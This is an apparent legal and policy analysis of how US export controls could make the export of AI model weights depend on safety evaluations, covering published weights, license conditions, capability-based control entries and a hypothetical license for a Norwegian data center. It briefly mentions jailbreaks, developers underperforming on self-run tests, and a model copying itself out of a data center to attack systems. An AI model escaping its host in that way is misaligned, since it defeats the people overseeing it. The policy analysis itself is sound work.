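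BIS could write a similar control for weights. It might require a license to send a frontier model to a foreign data center if the exporter knows the host will offer the model to the public, and then consider test results when reviewing the application. The June letter is recent evidence that BIS wants to control access to models, but five months later it chose this indirect method for access to chips, which suggests it still doubts it can license a remote service directly.

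The indirect method has a gap. Chips that stay in the United States are never exported, so the new control apparently does not stop a Chinese company from renting them in Virginia. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) describes a House bill from June aimed at such rentals, but the bill would only allow, not require, cloud providers to report suspected misuse to Commerce.

A testing requirement for exported weights would have the same gap, because a developer could avoid it by keeping the weights in the United States and serving foreign users from there. The distance would rarely cause a noticeable delay. Paris is about 6,000 kilometers from Virginia, and a round trip through optical fiber takes about 60 milliseconds, much less than a large model usually takes to write an answer. Local data rules and a shortage of American computing power are stronger reasons to host abroad.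 The requirement would work best on developers that need foreign data centers enough to accept the tests.

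## Published weights

BIS can refuse a license to host weights abroad only while the weights are unpublished. Once a developer posts them for anyone to download, they are generally no longer subject to the EAR or to any testing requirement that BIS might have attached to a license. A developer willing to publish its weights can therefore avoid an export-based testing requirement, unless BIS changes its rules on published items.

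### What counts as published

In Part 734, BIS excludes published information and software from the EAR. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines unclassified technology or software as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and public websites. The exclusion covers both technology and software, so it doesn't matter here whether weights are one or the other.

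If the California developer posts its weights on a public website, it can then send the same file directly to a company in Brazil without BIS's permission, even if the control list covered that file the day before. An is-informed letter probably couldn't prevent that transfer, because BIS writes that items outside the EAR "are not affected by these regulations". Treasury's sanctions would still apply, as would BIS's limits on helping certain foreign weapons and military-intelligence programs.

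BIS has defended the exclusion on principle and on practical grounds. It wrote in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), a rule on gun exports, that the criteria for published items support the free exchange of public information. Harvard Law Review similarly links the exclusion to First Amendment values. BIS made the practical argument when explaining a 2011 change to its encryption rules, in a passage quoted in Visual Compliance's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software*. It argued that once software is publicly available, any end user can download it without restriction. Requiring a license for one shipment achieves little if the recipient can get the same file from a website.

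The practical argument is strong for weights that have been online for months but much weaker for weights that a developer is still planning to post.

### Four hard cases

Many developers release weights under a click-through license, which users accept before downloading. The weights probably still count as published if anyone can accept the terms. Under BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, encryption source code counts as publicly available even if users must agree to pay a royalty on products they develop from it. That provision covers only encryption source code, but there is no obvious reason to be stricter about weights.

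Terms that forbid users to pass the file on are riskier, because the definition requires that further dissemination be unrestricted. But BIS may not apply the definition strictly. BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* gives free apps as common examples of publicly available items, and apps often come with terms against redistribution. Terms that restrict only how people use a model, such as a ban on weapons work, don't restrict its dissemination.

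Sharing weights with a few vetted researchers doesn't normally count as publishing them, because the public still can't get them. But the definition of "published" also covers work that someone submits to researchers conducting fundamental research, intending to make it public once it is accepted for publication. The work can be a dataset, an algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge", a phrase that could plausibly cover weights.

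A developer planning an open release could therefore argue that it is allowed to send the weights to a university team in Paris for safety tests before the release. The provision doesn't fit this case exactly, since no journal has to accept a model before its developer posts it. A developer that intends to keep its weights secret can't make this argument. So if BIS controlled weights again, it might be legally easier to have foreign researchers test an open model than a closed one.

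It is less clear whether **leaked weights** count as published. The definition doesn't specify who must make the item available, so a literal reading would cover weights that a thief posts on a file-sharing site. But the developer keeps its rights in the file, and these arguably restrict further dissemination. It would also be odd if stealing and posting the weights freed them from control. Under the 2025 rule, a leak that counted as publication might have raised the moving floor and exempted other companies' closed models.

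Neither reading helps BIS much in practice. If leaked weights remained subject to the EAR, BIS could punish American companies for passing them on, but it couldn't retrieve the copies. The thief's original export would still be a violation if it had required a license.

Fable 5 was widely used, but its weights stayed secret. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic had a "plausible out" from the June 2026 directive through the exclusion for published software, which covers software that "has been widely disseminated". This seems wrong, because the definition of "published" requires that the public can get the technology or software itself and pass it on. Anthropic's customers received only the model's answers, so they had no file to redistribute.

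The reference to subscriptions doesn't change this. Anyone could subscribe to Fable 5, but subscribers could only use the model and didn't receive a copy. The exclusion might cover an answer that a customer posts publicly, but posting the answer wouldn't publish the model.

Anthropic's better argument, that using a hosted model isn't an export, is hard to reconcile with the claim that Fable 5 was published. If customers don't receive the model when they send it a prompt, Anthropic can hardly have published it by letting them send prompts.

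### The exceptions for encryption and guns

BIS itself chose to exclude published material from the EAR. It says Part 734 describes how far it has used its legal authority, not the limits of that authority. According to the Harvard Law Review, Congress itself barred controls on "informational materials" under the main sanctions statute, but the EAR have no such limit. BIS has already made exceptions to its exclusion for encryption software and certain gun files.

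BIS says it controls encryption software because of its "functional capacity to encrypt information", not because of any ideas the software conveys. Still, it has greatly relaxed its rules for published code. Publishing encryption source code now takes it outside the EAR, though a developer using "non-standard cryptography" (roughly, methods that no recognized standards body has adopted) must also email BIS a copy or the web address. A developer that sent a copy must send a new one when the cryptographic functions change, but one that sent a web address only has to report a change of address.

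The rules for object code are tighter. Published encryption object code is not subject to the EAR if the matching source code is also public and meets the notice rule. In 2011, BIS created another route for mass-market products, in which the developer first classifies the product under the encryption rules and then releases it to the public.

Export controls can also depend on the medium. A printed book of encryption source code is automatically outside the EAR, but the same code in electronic form has to qualify under the rules for published code.

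BIS was stricter about guns. In 2020 it took over export controls on many firearms from the State Department, whose rules treated unrestricted posting of technical data online as an export that needed permission. Under Commerce's definition of "published", posting a file for a 3D-printed gun would have taken it outside the EAR. BIS first proposed to keep that definition unchanged, but it added an exception for such files after receiving nearly 3,000 comments on the wider proposal, many from people worried about printed guns.

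Under the exception, files for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, stay subject to the EAR when someone posts them on the internet in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. BIS did not restrict books, magazines or library collections, or stop Americans from mailing the files to each other within the United States. It argued that limiting the spread of such "functional" files does not violate the First Amendment.

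An injunction delayed the change until the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted it in April 2021. International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate, BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021) reports that gun files of this kind stopped qualifying for the publication exclusion on May 26 of that year.

| What someone posts online, free to all | Does it leave the EAR? |
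|---|---|
| Ordinary software or technology | Yes |
| Encryption source code using standard methods | Yes |
| Encryption source code using non-standard methods | Yes, if the developer notifies BIS |
| Encryption object code (not mass-market) | Yes, if the matching source code is public and meets the notice rule |
| A gun file ready for a 3D printer | No |
| Model weights | Yes |

### Could BIS make an exception for weights?

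BIS could probably draft such a rule fairly easily. The rule might keep the weights of models above some threshold subject to the EAR even when a developer posts them online. Weights resemble computer files for making guns in that people want them mainly for what a machine can do with them, rather than for the ideas they express.

The comparison is limited because a gun file is for making a gun, whereas the same weights can be used to write a poem, debug a program or help plan a cyberattack. BIS could keep the gun exception narrow by naming the product and the file format. To write an equally narrow exception for weights, it would have to say which abilities make a model dangerous enough to control, and it would need evaluations to find out which models have them. A threshold based on training operations would be easier to apply but would cover many harmless uses.

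The gun exception also preserved a restriction that already existed under the State Department's rules. An exception for weights would newly restrict publishing them, which developers have been free to do, and people around the world already build on published weights. It would also face objections about prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

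Removing published weights from the exclusion would not by itself create a general license requirement, because most of them would then be classified as EAR99. Posting them publicly might still require a license, because people in embargoed countries such as Iran could download them, but BIS would do better to write a new control list entry than to rely on the embargoes.

A milder option would be to follow the approach of the encryption rules. BIS already exempts some encryption code from the EAR only if the developer takes another step, such as sending a notice or publishing the source code. It could similarly exempt weights only after the developer has sent the government a copy or published a report of its evaluations. Officials would get information about the model but couldn't veto its release, although a developer that skipped the step would still risk violating the EAR.

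### Before and after the first upload

Any such exception would work much better on a first release than on copies already in circulation. Before release, one company usually holds the weights, BIS can identify it, and a failed test can still affect the release. After release, BIS would have to control an unknown number of people with identical files. An American model legally remains a US-origin item wherever it is, so BIS could write a rule covering foreigners who share it with each other, but it would have little hope of enforcing that rule.

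BIS does not currently restrict the first release of weights. Visual Compliance reports that when BIS changed the encryption rules in 2011, it said there were "no regulatory restrictions" on making the affected software publicly available. Because BIS treats weights the same way, a developer may need permission to send a file privately to one Brazilian company but not to publish it for everyone in Brazil.

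An is-informed letter might complicate the exclusion for published weights if it reached a developer just before a planned release. The weights would still be unpublished, so BIS could argue that uploading them was an export without the required license. The developer could reply that the upload published the weights and took them outside the EAR. The developer's argument fits BIS's past treatment of published software better, but few companies would want to risk criminal penalties to test it.

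### The incentive to publish

Suppose the California developer applies for a license to put its weights in a data center in Brazil, and BIS offers to approve the application if an outside laboratory first tests whether the model can help make biological weapons. The developer could withdraw the application and publish the weights online instead. Anyone, including the Brazilian data center, could then download them, and BIS could no longer require the test. If the model was dangerous, trying to require the test would have led to a worse outcome than granting the license without conditions.

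Most leading closed developers would probably not publish their weights to avoid testing. They make money by selling access to models that are very expensive to train, and publishing the weights would let any cloud company sell the same model. A few months of testing would usually cost less. The incentive to publish is stronger for companies that earn their money elsewhere, such as from chips or cloud services, for developers that were already considering it, and when a model is older and its sales are falling.

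Developers who avoid export controls by publishing their weights may also avoid the government's voluntary reviews. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported in August 2026 that the White House's new framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. The evidence is a leak, and in October Conner still listed the framework's coverage as an open question.

BIS knew about this gap when it wrote the January 2025 rule. *The Parting Blow*, a summary of the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, attributes the exemption for published weights to the general exclusion, but BIS had also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. Because that judgment was about early 2025, it would not justify the gap indefinitely.

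### Should export law control open models before release?

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, had considered the question in a 2024 report. NTIA supported developers' ability to release weights widely "at this time", but its *Recommendations* advised the government to collect evidence about open models, evaluate it and act if the risks grew. NTIA also wanted to keep the option of restricting some future classes of weights if their risks sufficiently outweighed their benefits.

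Political opinion has since moved toward open models. In August 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had suggested the administration opposed export controls on such models. He recalled that policymakers had been debating a ban on open weights a year earlier. In October 2026, Vagle described open-weight models as "surging in popularity".

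The government has also become more willing to restrict models. NTIA wrote its report before BIS had controlled any weights, and two years before Commerce used export law against a closed model because of its cyber abilities. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that by the summer of 2026, some officials were suggesting export controls on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Companies campaigned against the idea.

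NTIA's plan to gather evidence first still makes sense, because the government can study today's models and then restrict a future class of them. But it can't usefully restrict a model that is already public, so if nobody examines the strongest open models before release, the first good evidence that one is dangerous may arrive too late to help. This is the best argument for requiring tests before publication, and it holds even if most open models are safe. Tech Policy Press takes a similar position, calling a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but arguing that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

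The main objections concern the harm export controls could do and whether they would work. Just Security published an argument that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access. On this view, the controls would also hurt American innovation while doing little about foreign risks or misuse at home. The argument proposes judging each model separately instead. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that defensive AI tools spread more widely when open and closed models are both available, and calls for the government to drop export controls that fail to achieve their aims. Just Security has also published the concern that shutting down American open models would send users to Chinese ones.

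These objections are stronger against a license that limits who may download a model than against a one-time test before release, after which anyone could download the weights without an identity check. Such a test would still cost money and delay releases, which would be hardest on universities and small companies. If BIS demanded proof that nobody could ever remove the model's safeguards, the test could also become a ban in practice, because no open-weight developer could provide that proof. A high threshold for which models need testing and a published standard for passing would address much of this, but BIS has neither.

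### What export controls can do after publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something people need for an activity, so a government can block the activity by controlling it. Anyone can copy published weights for almost nothing, so a useful chokepoint has to be something else that is scarce.

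Advanced chips are the most obvious candidate, because a large model needs them whether or not its weights are public. BIS's November 2026 rule requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. The rule could limit how widely Chinese companies use a published model through foreign data centers, even though BIS can't require a license for the weights.

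The new license requirement would not stop a small group from running a single copy of a trillion-parameter model. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could just hold the model's 2-terabyte file, and its working data would need a few more. Those 25 chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 395,000, roughly 3% of the level at which the requirement applies. The rule is therefore much better at limiting large-scale training, or service to millions of users, than at stopping a small group from using a dangerous model.

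Hosting services are a less promising point of control. Many people use open models through a cloud company instead of running them on their own chips, and that company can monitor requests and close accounts. But published weights are outside the EAR, and BIS has generally not treated remote use as an export, so other laws would have to require the monitoring. A user with enough chips could also run the model without a hosting service.

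BIS has more power over new versions that companies keep private. In its encryption guidance, BIS says a new product isn't publicly available merely because it contains public code. If the same principle applies to weights, a company that privately trains an open model to find software flaws has made a new, unpublished item. BIS could require a license to export it and ask for tests before granting one. That would be worthwhile if the extra training added the dangerous ability, but if the original model already had it, anyone refused the new version could download the original.

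## Making a license depend on evaluations

BIS has not published any rule that makes the export of an AI model depend on an evaluation. It could write such a rule in at least five ways, shown in the table below. All but the last would require BIS to first restore a license requirement for weights, because general-purpose weights are now probably EAR99. The last, which places terms on chips, could rely on license requirements that already exist.

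| Form | Who tests | What they measure | When | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition in an individual license | CAISI or an approved laboratory | Whatever BIS specifies for that model | Before BIS decides, or before the weights leave | BIS refuses the license, or the developer can't use it |
| License exception | CAISI or an approved laboratory | Published criteria | Before the developer relies on the exception | The developer must apply for a license |
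| Control list entry | The developer | The ability named in the entry | Before the developer classifies the weights | A high score triggers a license requirement |
| Technical review | The developer, with CAISI checking | Abilities described in a filing | During a fixed wait before export | BIS demands a license |
| Terms on chips or data centers | The model's developer or a laboratory, with the operator checking the certificate | Models that run on the chips | Before the operator hosts a model | The operator loses its permission to receive chips |

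### Measuring an item and judging its safety

The closest precedent is the laboratory testing in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January 2026 rule on selling chips to China. The rule covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. BIS used to presume it would refuse these exports, but now considers them case by case if the exporter accepts the testing and the rule's other terms.

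The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It checks figures such as processing performance and memory bandwidth, and may test a representative sample that it chooses instead of every chip. The exporter must send BIS the laboratory's certificate before shipping. If an exporter offers neither the certificate nor a commitment to supply it, BIS goes back to presuming denial.

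The laboratory only confirms that the chip is what the exporter says it is. BIS said in its press release that the testing would verify the chips' "performance and security", but the rule doesn't specify a security test. The laboratory also doesn't consider what a buyer might do with an H200. BIS made that judgment itself when it set the performance limits.

A laboratory can easily confirm that a developer is exporting the version of a model it described by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Measuring what the model can do is more difficult. An H200 chip has the same processing performance in any competent laboratory, but a model's score depends on how hard the testers try. A model that fails a hacking task may succeed with better prompts, more attempts or some extra training, so a low score doesn't prove that it lacks the ability.

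Someone then has to decide how much ability is too much, which no measurement can settle. Anyone who steals the weights can remove the model's safeguards, so an evaluation for a weights export should mainly test the model without them. CAISI's reported tests of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 are more relevant to misuse of a model that its developer hosts.

### A condition in an individual license

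Under section 750.7 of the EAR (part of BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*), a license authorizes the export of the items described in the application, for the stated use and to the stated parties, "unless limited by a condition set out in a license". The section doesn't list what conditions may cover, so it doesn't rule out requiring evaluations, but BIS would still have to show that ECRA allows it to use license conditions for this purpose.

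A testing duty in a license would be easier to enforce than the promises Anthropic made in June 2026. It would also require someone to investigate the item itself, whereas some familiar BIS conditions limit what people do with an item. BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* gives examples such as bans on military use and on unauthorized reexport, which BIS stopped using routinely in December 2014 because they repeated the regulations.

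BIS could wait for the test results before deciding on the application, or approve it on condition that the weights stay in the United States until an evaluator certifies the model. The chip rule allows the second option by letting an exporter apply with a commitment to supply the certificate before shipping.

Testing after approval would make it much easier for BIS to meet its 90-day deadline, but BIS would have to write the pass mark into the license before anyone had seen the results. If BIS waited for the results before deciding on the license, officials could take unexpected findings into account, which seems better while nobody agrees on what a model should have to pass.

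The licensing rules for satellite launches offer a precedent for bringing in outside experts. Under Part 750, the applicant must get the Defense Department to approve a plan for controlling technology transfers, and the National Security Agency to approve a similar plan for encryption technology. The time this takes doesn't count toward the 90 days. BIS could write a similar provision for CAISI's evaluations. The precedent is only partial, because the two agencies approve arrangements for protecting technology and don't judge whether the satellite itself is dangerous.

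### A license exception for evaluated models

Developers would probably prefer a license exception, because it would let them export without waiting for BIS to decide. BIS would add the exception to Part 740 of the EAR, which contains the existing exceptions. One condition might be that CAISI or an approved laboratory has tested the model and found its abilities below stated limits. A developer whose model exceeded those limits could still apply for an individual license.

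BIS's January 2025 exception for American and allied companies came close to an evaluation requirement because it called for a yearly outside check of the data center. The exception's conditions were about security, although Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule as giving access to those willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". BIS could reissue the exception with a model evaluation added.

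An exporter decides for itself whether it qualifies for a license exception, and it violates the EAR if it decides wrongly and exports without a license. BIS would therefore have to publish the tests and the limits, or have an evaluator issue a certificate the exporter could rely on. BIS would need certificates if the tests were classified, like the cyber benchmarks President Trump ordered in June 2026.

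BIS could avoid setting a pass mark by requiring only that the developer complete an evaluation and submit the results. The government would then learn about the model before it went abroad. But a developer with alarming results could still export the weights unless BIS blocked the export with an is-informed letter, so officials would have to read the reports quickly.

### A control list entry based on capability

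BIS could list models by what they can do instead of by the number of operations used to train them, the measure it used in 2025. It would use the same power to put items on the control list. For example, an entry might cover the unpublished weights of any model that, without its safeguards, completes more than a stated share of a set of cyberattack exercises. A developer would have to run the exercises to find out whether its model was covered.

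Basing the license requirement on evaluations would target dangerous models more accurately than a compute threshold. It could cover a small model trained cheaply for hacking and leave out a large one that was bad at it. But the developer would be testing its own model and would benefit from a low score, which it could get by not trying very hard. BIS would therefore need to specify how many attempts the testers must make, which tools the model may use and whether testers must train it further.

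Honest developers would also face some legal risk, because a mistaken classification doesn't remove a license requirement. They could ask BIS to classify the model, but BIS has only 14 days to answer. That may be long enough to check a chip's data sheet but is probably too short to test a frontier model.

BIS could publish an entry quickly through its temporary 0Y521 series. The Y is replaced by a letter for the type of item, so weights would be 0E521 if BIS treated them as technology again. Under Part 742 of the EAR, BIS can list an item in the series if the Defense and State Departments agree, and exporters then need a license for every country except Canada. A listing lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry.

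Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521 once it has identified the technical parameters of the models that concern it, giving developers a common understanding of the thresholds. The entry would be public and apply to every developer, which would address two of the main complaints about the letter to Anthropic. BIS wouldn't have to invite comments before adding it.

BIS used the series for AI software in January 2020, when it listed software for training neural networks to recognize objects in geospatial images. That entry described the software's features, so a company could check its own product against the entry without a performance test. An entry based on dangerous abilities would be harder to write, and 0Y521 doesn't solve the problem of measuring those abilities. BIS could begin with a cruder threshold, such as the number of operations used in training, and use the year to develop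 a better one.

### A technical review before export

BIS already reviews some encryption products before companies export them. License Exception ENC lets companies export these products without an individual license, but for certain categories they must first file a classification request with BIS. In an older version of its *Guidelines for Submitting Review Requests for Encryption Items*, BIS asks for a form and supporting documentation.

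According to BIS's *License Exception ENC*, a company can export one group of encryption products to a list of favored countries as soon as it files with BIS. It must wait 30 days before exporting to most other countries, and it can't use the exception for countries such as Iran and Cuba. A company that applies for a license must instead wait for BIS to approve it. For some products, such as network infrastructure, BIS also requires sales reports twice a year.

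BIS later dropped the wait for most mass-market encryption products. *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) let companies export them as soon as they registered electronically, provided they reported their own classifications every year. BIS still required a request and a 30-day wait for a few categories. As officials learned which AI models rarely caused concern, they could narrow the review of models in the same way.

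For weights, the developer could file its evaluation results, explain how it got them, and give CAISI access to the model. It could then export to allies immediately and to most other countries after a fixed wait, unless BIS objected and required a license. A thirty-day wait may be too short for a full evaluation, but it could be enough for CAISI to check the developer's work and repeat the most important tests.

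The timetable and the lighter treatment of allies carry over well from encryption controls, but the reliance on paperwork does not. Engineers choose an encryption product's algorithms and key lengths, so they can write them down. A model's developer can't list all its abilities, because many emerge from training without anyone designing them. Officials who relied on the filing would learn only about the abilities the developer had looked for and found.

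If the main danger is theft, which can also happen in allied countries, BIS might want CAISI to finish testing the most capable models before allowing their export, even to an ally.

### Terms on chips and data centers abroad

BIS can also influence which models run abroad by setting terms for the chips. It did so through the validated end-user program, which it extended to data centers in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the approval letter could require the operator to add physical and digital security or block certain people's access.

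In January 2025, BIS added more detailed terms in its *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*. Operators needed BIS's permission to train a model covered by 4E091 outside the 19 listed places, or to train one for a customer based outside them. They also had to send BIS a count of their chips twice a year, keep records for five years, and tell BIS if they stopped meeting any requirement. BIS could withdraw an operator's status in one country or worldwide.

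The only testing in these terms was of the data center's security. One of the federal security controls that BIS listed, CA-8(3), has testers try to get past a site's physical barriers.

BIS could borrow this structure by forbidding approved operators to host a model above some threshold without an evaluation certificate. The big advantage over a license for weights is that this rule could cover open-weight models too. But operators often don't know what their customers run on rented chips. BIS would have to require operators to ask them, perhaps only customers that rent a lot of computing power.

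An operator would accept such terms only if it had no easier way to get chips. BIS specified that a company rejected from the program could still get ordinary licenses, and that the rejection did not create a new license requirement. According to Gayed, the November 2026 rule removed the framework for data centers. An ordinary data center in Norway now apparently needs no license for advanced chips unless it will serve large Chinese customers, so BIS would have little to bargain with there.

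BIS has more influence over data centers that already serve large Chinese customers, because the November rule gives these data centers 90 days to get a license. BIS could add evaluation terms to those licenses. The January 2026 chip rule already requires that, if a Chinese buyer rents out the chips, the exporter verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. BIS was therefore using chip licenses to control some weights while it wasn't enforcing 4E091.

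### An application to host a model in Norway

The following example uses the actual time limits in Part 750 but a hypothetical control. Suppose BIS has listed the weights of models with strong cyber abilities under 0E521 and says it will approve exports to allies if satisfied with the evaluation and the site's security. The California developer wants to run such a model in its own data center in Norway.

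The developer applies electronically and encloses its own test results. It identifies the model by version and hash, says it will use the copy to serve European customers, and names its Norwegian subsidiary and the company that owns the building. It should describe all this carefully, because the license will cover only what the application describes. It should also ask CAISI to start testing before it files, since the legal time limit starts running only when BIS registers the application.

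BIS has nine days to check the classification and then decide the application, ask for more information or refer it to other agencies. Those agencies then have ten days to point out anything missing. Suppose that on day 15 the Defense Department asks for a CAISI evaluation of the model without its safeguards, and the evaluation takes six weeks. Under Part 750, BIS would ask the developer for the report, and the time until the Defense Department received it would not count toward the time limits for review.

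If BIS asked CAISI directly for advice, no provision in Part 750 would clearly pause the license-processing clock unless the developer agreed to the delay. BIS can also pause the clock for a "pre-license check", which it may use to substantiate statements in an application. But that procedure is mainly for investigating the recipient, so it would be safer for BIS to ask the developer for CAISI's report.

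If the agencies disagree and each stage takes the maximum time, the steps add up to exactly 90 days:

| Counted day | Latest date for each step |
|---|---|
| 0 | BIS registers the application |
| 9 | BIS refers it to the other agencies |
| 39 | The agencies make their recommendations |
| 53 | The chair of the Operating Committee decides |
| 58 | An agency appeals |
| 69 | The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes |
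| 74 | An agency appeals again |
| 85 | The Export Administration Review Board votes |
| 90 | An agency appeals to the President |

With the six-week pause, day 90 falls 132 days after registration. Most of the 90 days are for settling disputes. If everyone agreed, BIS could decide as soon as it had the recommendations, 81 days after registration or earlier.

If an agency misses its 30-day deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection. An agency that recommends refusal must cite a basis in both the statute and the regulations, so officials worried by CAISI's report would still need a written licensing policy that connected its findings to a ground for denial. CAISI has no set role in this process, but BIS may refer applications to other agencies, so BIS could arguably give a formal role to NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to.

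Suppose CAISI finds that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks without its safeguards, but the agencies are satisfied that the Norwegian site is secure. BIS might approve the export with conditions such as these:

- The developer may send only the version whose hash CAISI recorded.
- It must keep the weights at the approved site and run the model with the safeguards described in the application.
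- It must promptly report attempted thefts and serious jailbreaks.
- It must have CAISI test later versions that meet a stated trigger.

The developer would have to tell its subsidiary and the building's owner in writing about any license conditions that applied to them. BIS should also consider who works at the site, because a license to release technology to a company normally covers its permanent foreign employees there. An Indian engineer on the subsidiary's staff, for example, could read the weights unless BIS added a condition against it. BIS could also shorten the license's usual four-year term, perhaps to one year for a frontier model.

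BIS might also decide to refuse the application. It would then have five days to send the developer its reasons, but it could leave out details that would harm national security, so the developer might not learn which classified test had caused the problem. The refusal would become final on the 45th day after the notice unless BIS told the developer it had changed its decision, and the developer would then have 45 days to appeal. Meanwhile, the developer could keep running the model in the United States.

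### Handling updates

Suppose BIS approves the export, and the developer later trains the model further to make it better at programming. Part 750 lets a license holder make some minor changes without telling BIS, such as rewording the item's description, but not "an actual change in the item to be shipped". The retrained weights are a different file and may have different abilities. Unless the license covers later versions, the developer probably needs a replacement license or a new one.

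An application can take 39 days just to reach the agencies' recommendations. If a developer released a new version every month, the versions it could offer in Norway would therefore keep lagging behind its latest release, and some would be obsolete before BIS approved them. The license needs a rule for which updates require another review.

An older version of BIS's encryption rule, License Exception ENC, suggests one approach. It describes review procedures for products whose "cryptographic functionality has been changed" since an earlier review. Engineers usually know when they have changed a product's encryption. But training a model to write better programs might also make it better at attacking software, and the developer won't know until someone tests it.

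BIS could instead base the trigger on the number of training operations. Its 2025 data-center guidelines let approved operators fine-tune a covered model with up to 25% of the operations used in its original training. For the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, that would allow 3 × 10^25 operations, more than half of what it took to train the 400-billion-parameter model from scratch. That limit is far too high for a safety review, since much less training can give a model a new skill.

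A better condition would require the developer to run a short, agreed set of tests on every update. The developer could export the new version immediately if its scores stayed close to those of the version CAISI had examined. A large increase in scores would require a new CAISI evaluation. The license might also require one after six months, in case many small changes had added up. The developer would still be testing its own model, but CAISI could repeat some of the tests to check that it was reporting the results honestly.

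Safeguards need a separate rule because a developer can change them without changing the weights. Anthropic's main fix in June 2026, for example, was a new classifier. If CAISI took the safeguards into account, the developer shouldn't be free to remove them. But the developer should be able to strengthen them immediately and notify BIS afterwards, because waiting for permission would leave a known weakness unfixed.

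### Setting a pass mark

A pass mark for safeguards could build on Anthropic's distinction between minor jailbreaks (which unlock behavior unlikely to be dangerous), narrow harmful ones and universal ones. For example, BIS might require that CAISI's experts find no universal jailbreak in 500 hours of trying. The time limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but the developer would at least know what standard it had to meet.

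Setting a limit on ability is harder. The most capable models may all be able to help with serious cyberattacks once someone removes their safeguards, so a strict limit would keep every frontier model out of Norway, while a loose one might never block any model. BIS could avoid this problem by making the license conditions depend on the evaluation result instead of setting one pass mark. A model with modest abilities could go to an ordinary commercial data center, a more dangerous one would need a highly secure site, and BIS would refuse a license only if no available site was secure enough.

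Testers should also compare the model with models whose weights are already published. BIS made this comparison for its moving floor in 2025 by counting training operations, but CAISI could compare the models directly by giving them the same tasks.

### Who would do the work

BIS leaves the assessment of frontier models to CAISI and probably doesn't have the expertise to do it itself. Licensing officers would still need to understand CAISI's reports well enough to turn them into license conditions and notice when a developer violated one. According to S&P Global, BIS was asking in July 2026 for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, but the increase wouldn't necessarily provide staff with those skills.

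A licensing system for models would also need many skilled testers, because evaluations would take far more expert time than BIS's usual applications. BIS expected its January 2026 chip rule to bring 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total. Anthropic says that testing Fable 5's safeguards before release took thousands of hours. The comparison is rough because BIS's estimate covers exporters' paperwork but not the laboratories' testing.

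BIS could have developers pay independent laboratories to test their models, as chip exporters do for their chips. This would help with routine tests, though only laboratories with security clearances could run classified ones. BIS would also have to be more careful about disqualifying laboratories. It can reject a chip laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use that laboratory then lose the more favorable review until they find another. If only a few laboratories could test frontier models, rejecting one might delay several developers at once.

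The number of evaluations could still be manageable, because few companies train frontier models. CAISI could test each version once and let the developer use the same report in license applications for Norway, Japan and every other destination. BIS would need to review only what differed between applications, mainly the recipient and the security of the site.

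## Limits in the export control statute

BIS has only the powers that Congress gave it, so a testing requirement has to fit within ECRA. The statute solidly supports requiring a test before a developer sends weights abroad, but it gives much weaker support to Commerce's June 2026 letter to one company, which cut off every foreign user of two hosted models.

### What Congress wanted export controls to do

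ECRA opens with a statement of policy, printed with the rest of the statute in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021). Congress told the government to use export controls "only to the extent necessary" to stop exports that would significantly strengthen another country's military at the expense of US security, or to further US foreign policy significantly. It also named the uses that worried it:

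- weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons
- terrorism
- military programs that could threaten the United States or its allies
- deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure

A model that can find and exploit software flaws comes under critical infrastructure, since an attacker could use it against a power company. A model that helps someone make a pathogen comes under weapons of mass destruction. BIS could therefore ask for cyber and biology tests within the statute's purposes. It would have trouble justifying a license that depended on whether a model gives bad medical advice or copies protected books, even if there is a good case for testing those things under another law.

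Tests for loss of control are harder to justify under the statute. A model that might copy itself out of a Norwegian data center and attack other systems is plainly a security problem, but Congress wrote the statute for items that people put to harmful uses. BIS would be safer presenting such a test as a check on the model's cyber abilities.

Congress defined "item", "technology" and "export" broadly, in terms close to those in the EAR. Weights should qualify as an item whether a court classifies them as software or as technology. The statute says that an export "includes" sending an item abroad and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, so BIS can argue that the definition also covers other transactions, such as remote use. But in both of these examples, either the item leaves the country or a foreign person receives technology or source code, and neither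 clearly happens when someone in Paris sends a prompt to a model hosted in the United States.

### Is an unsafe product an export problem?

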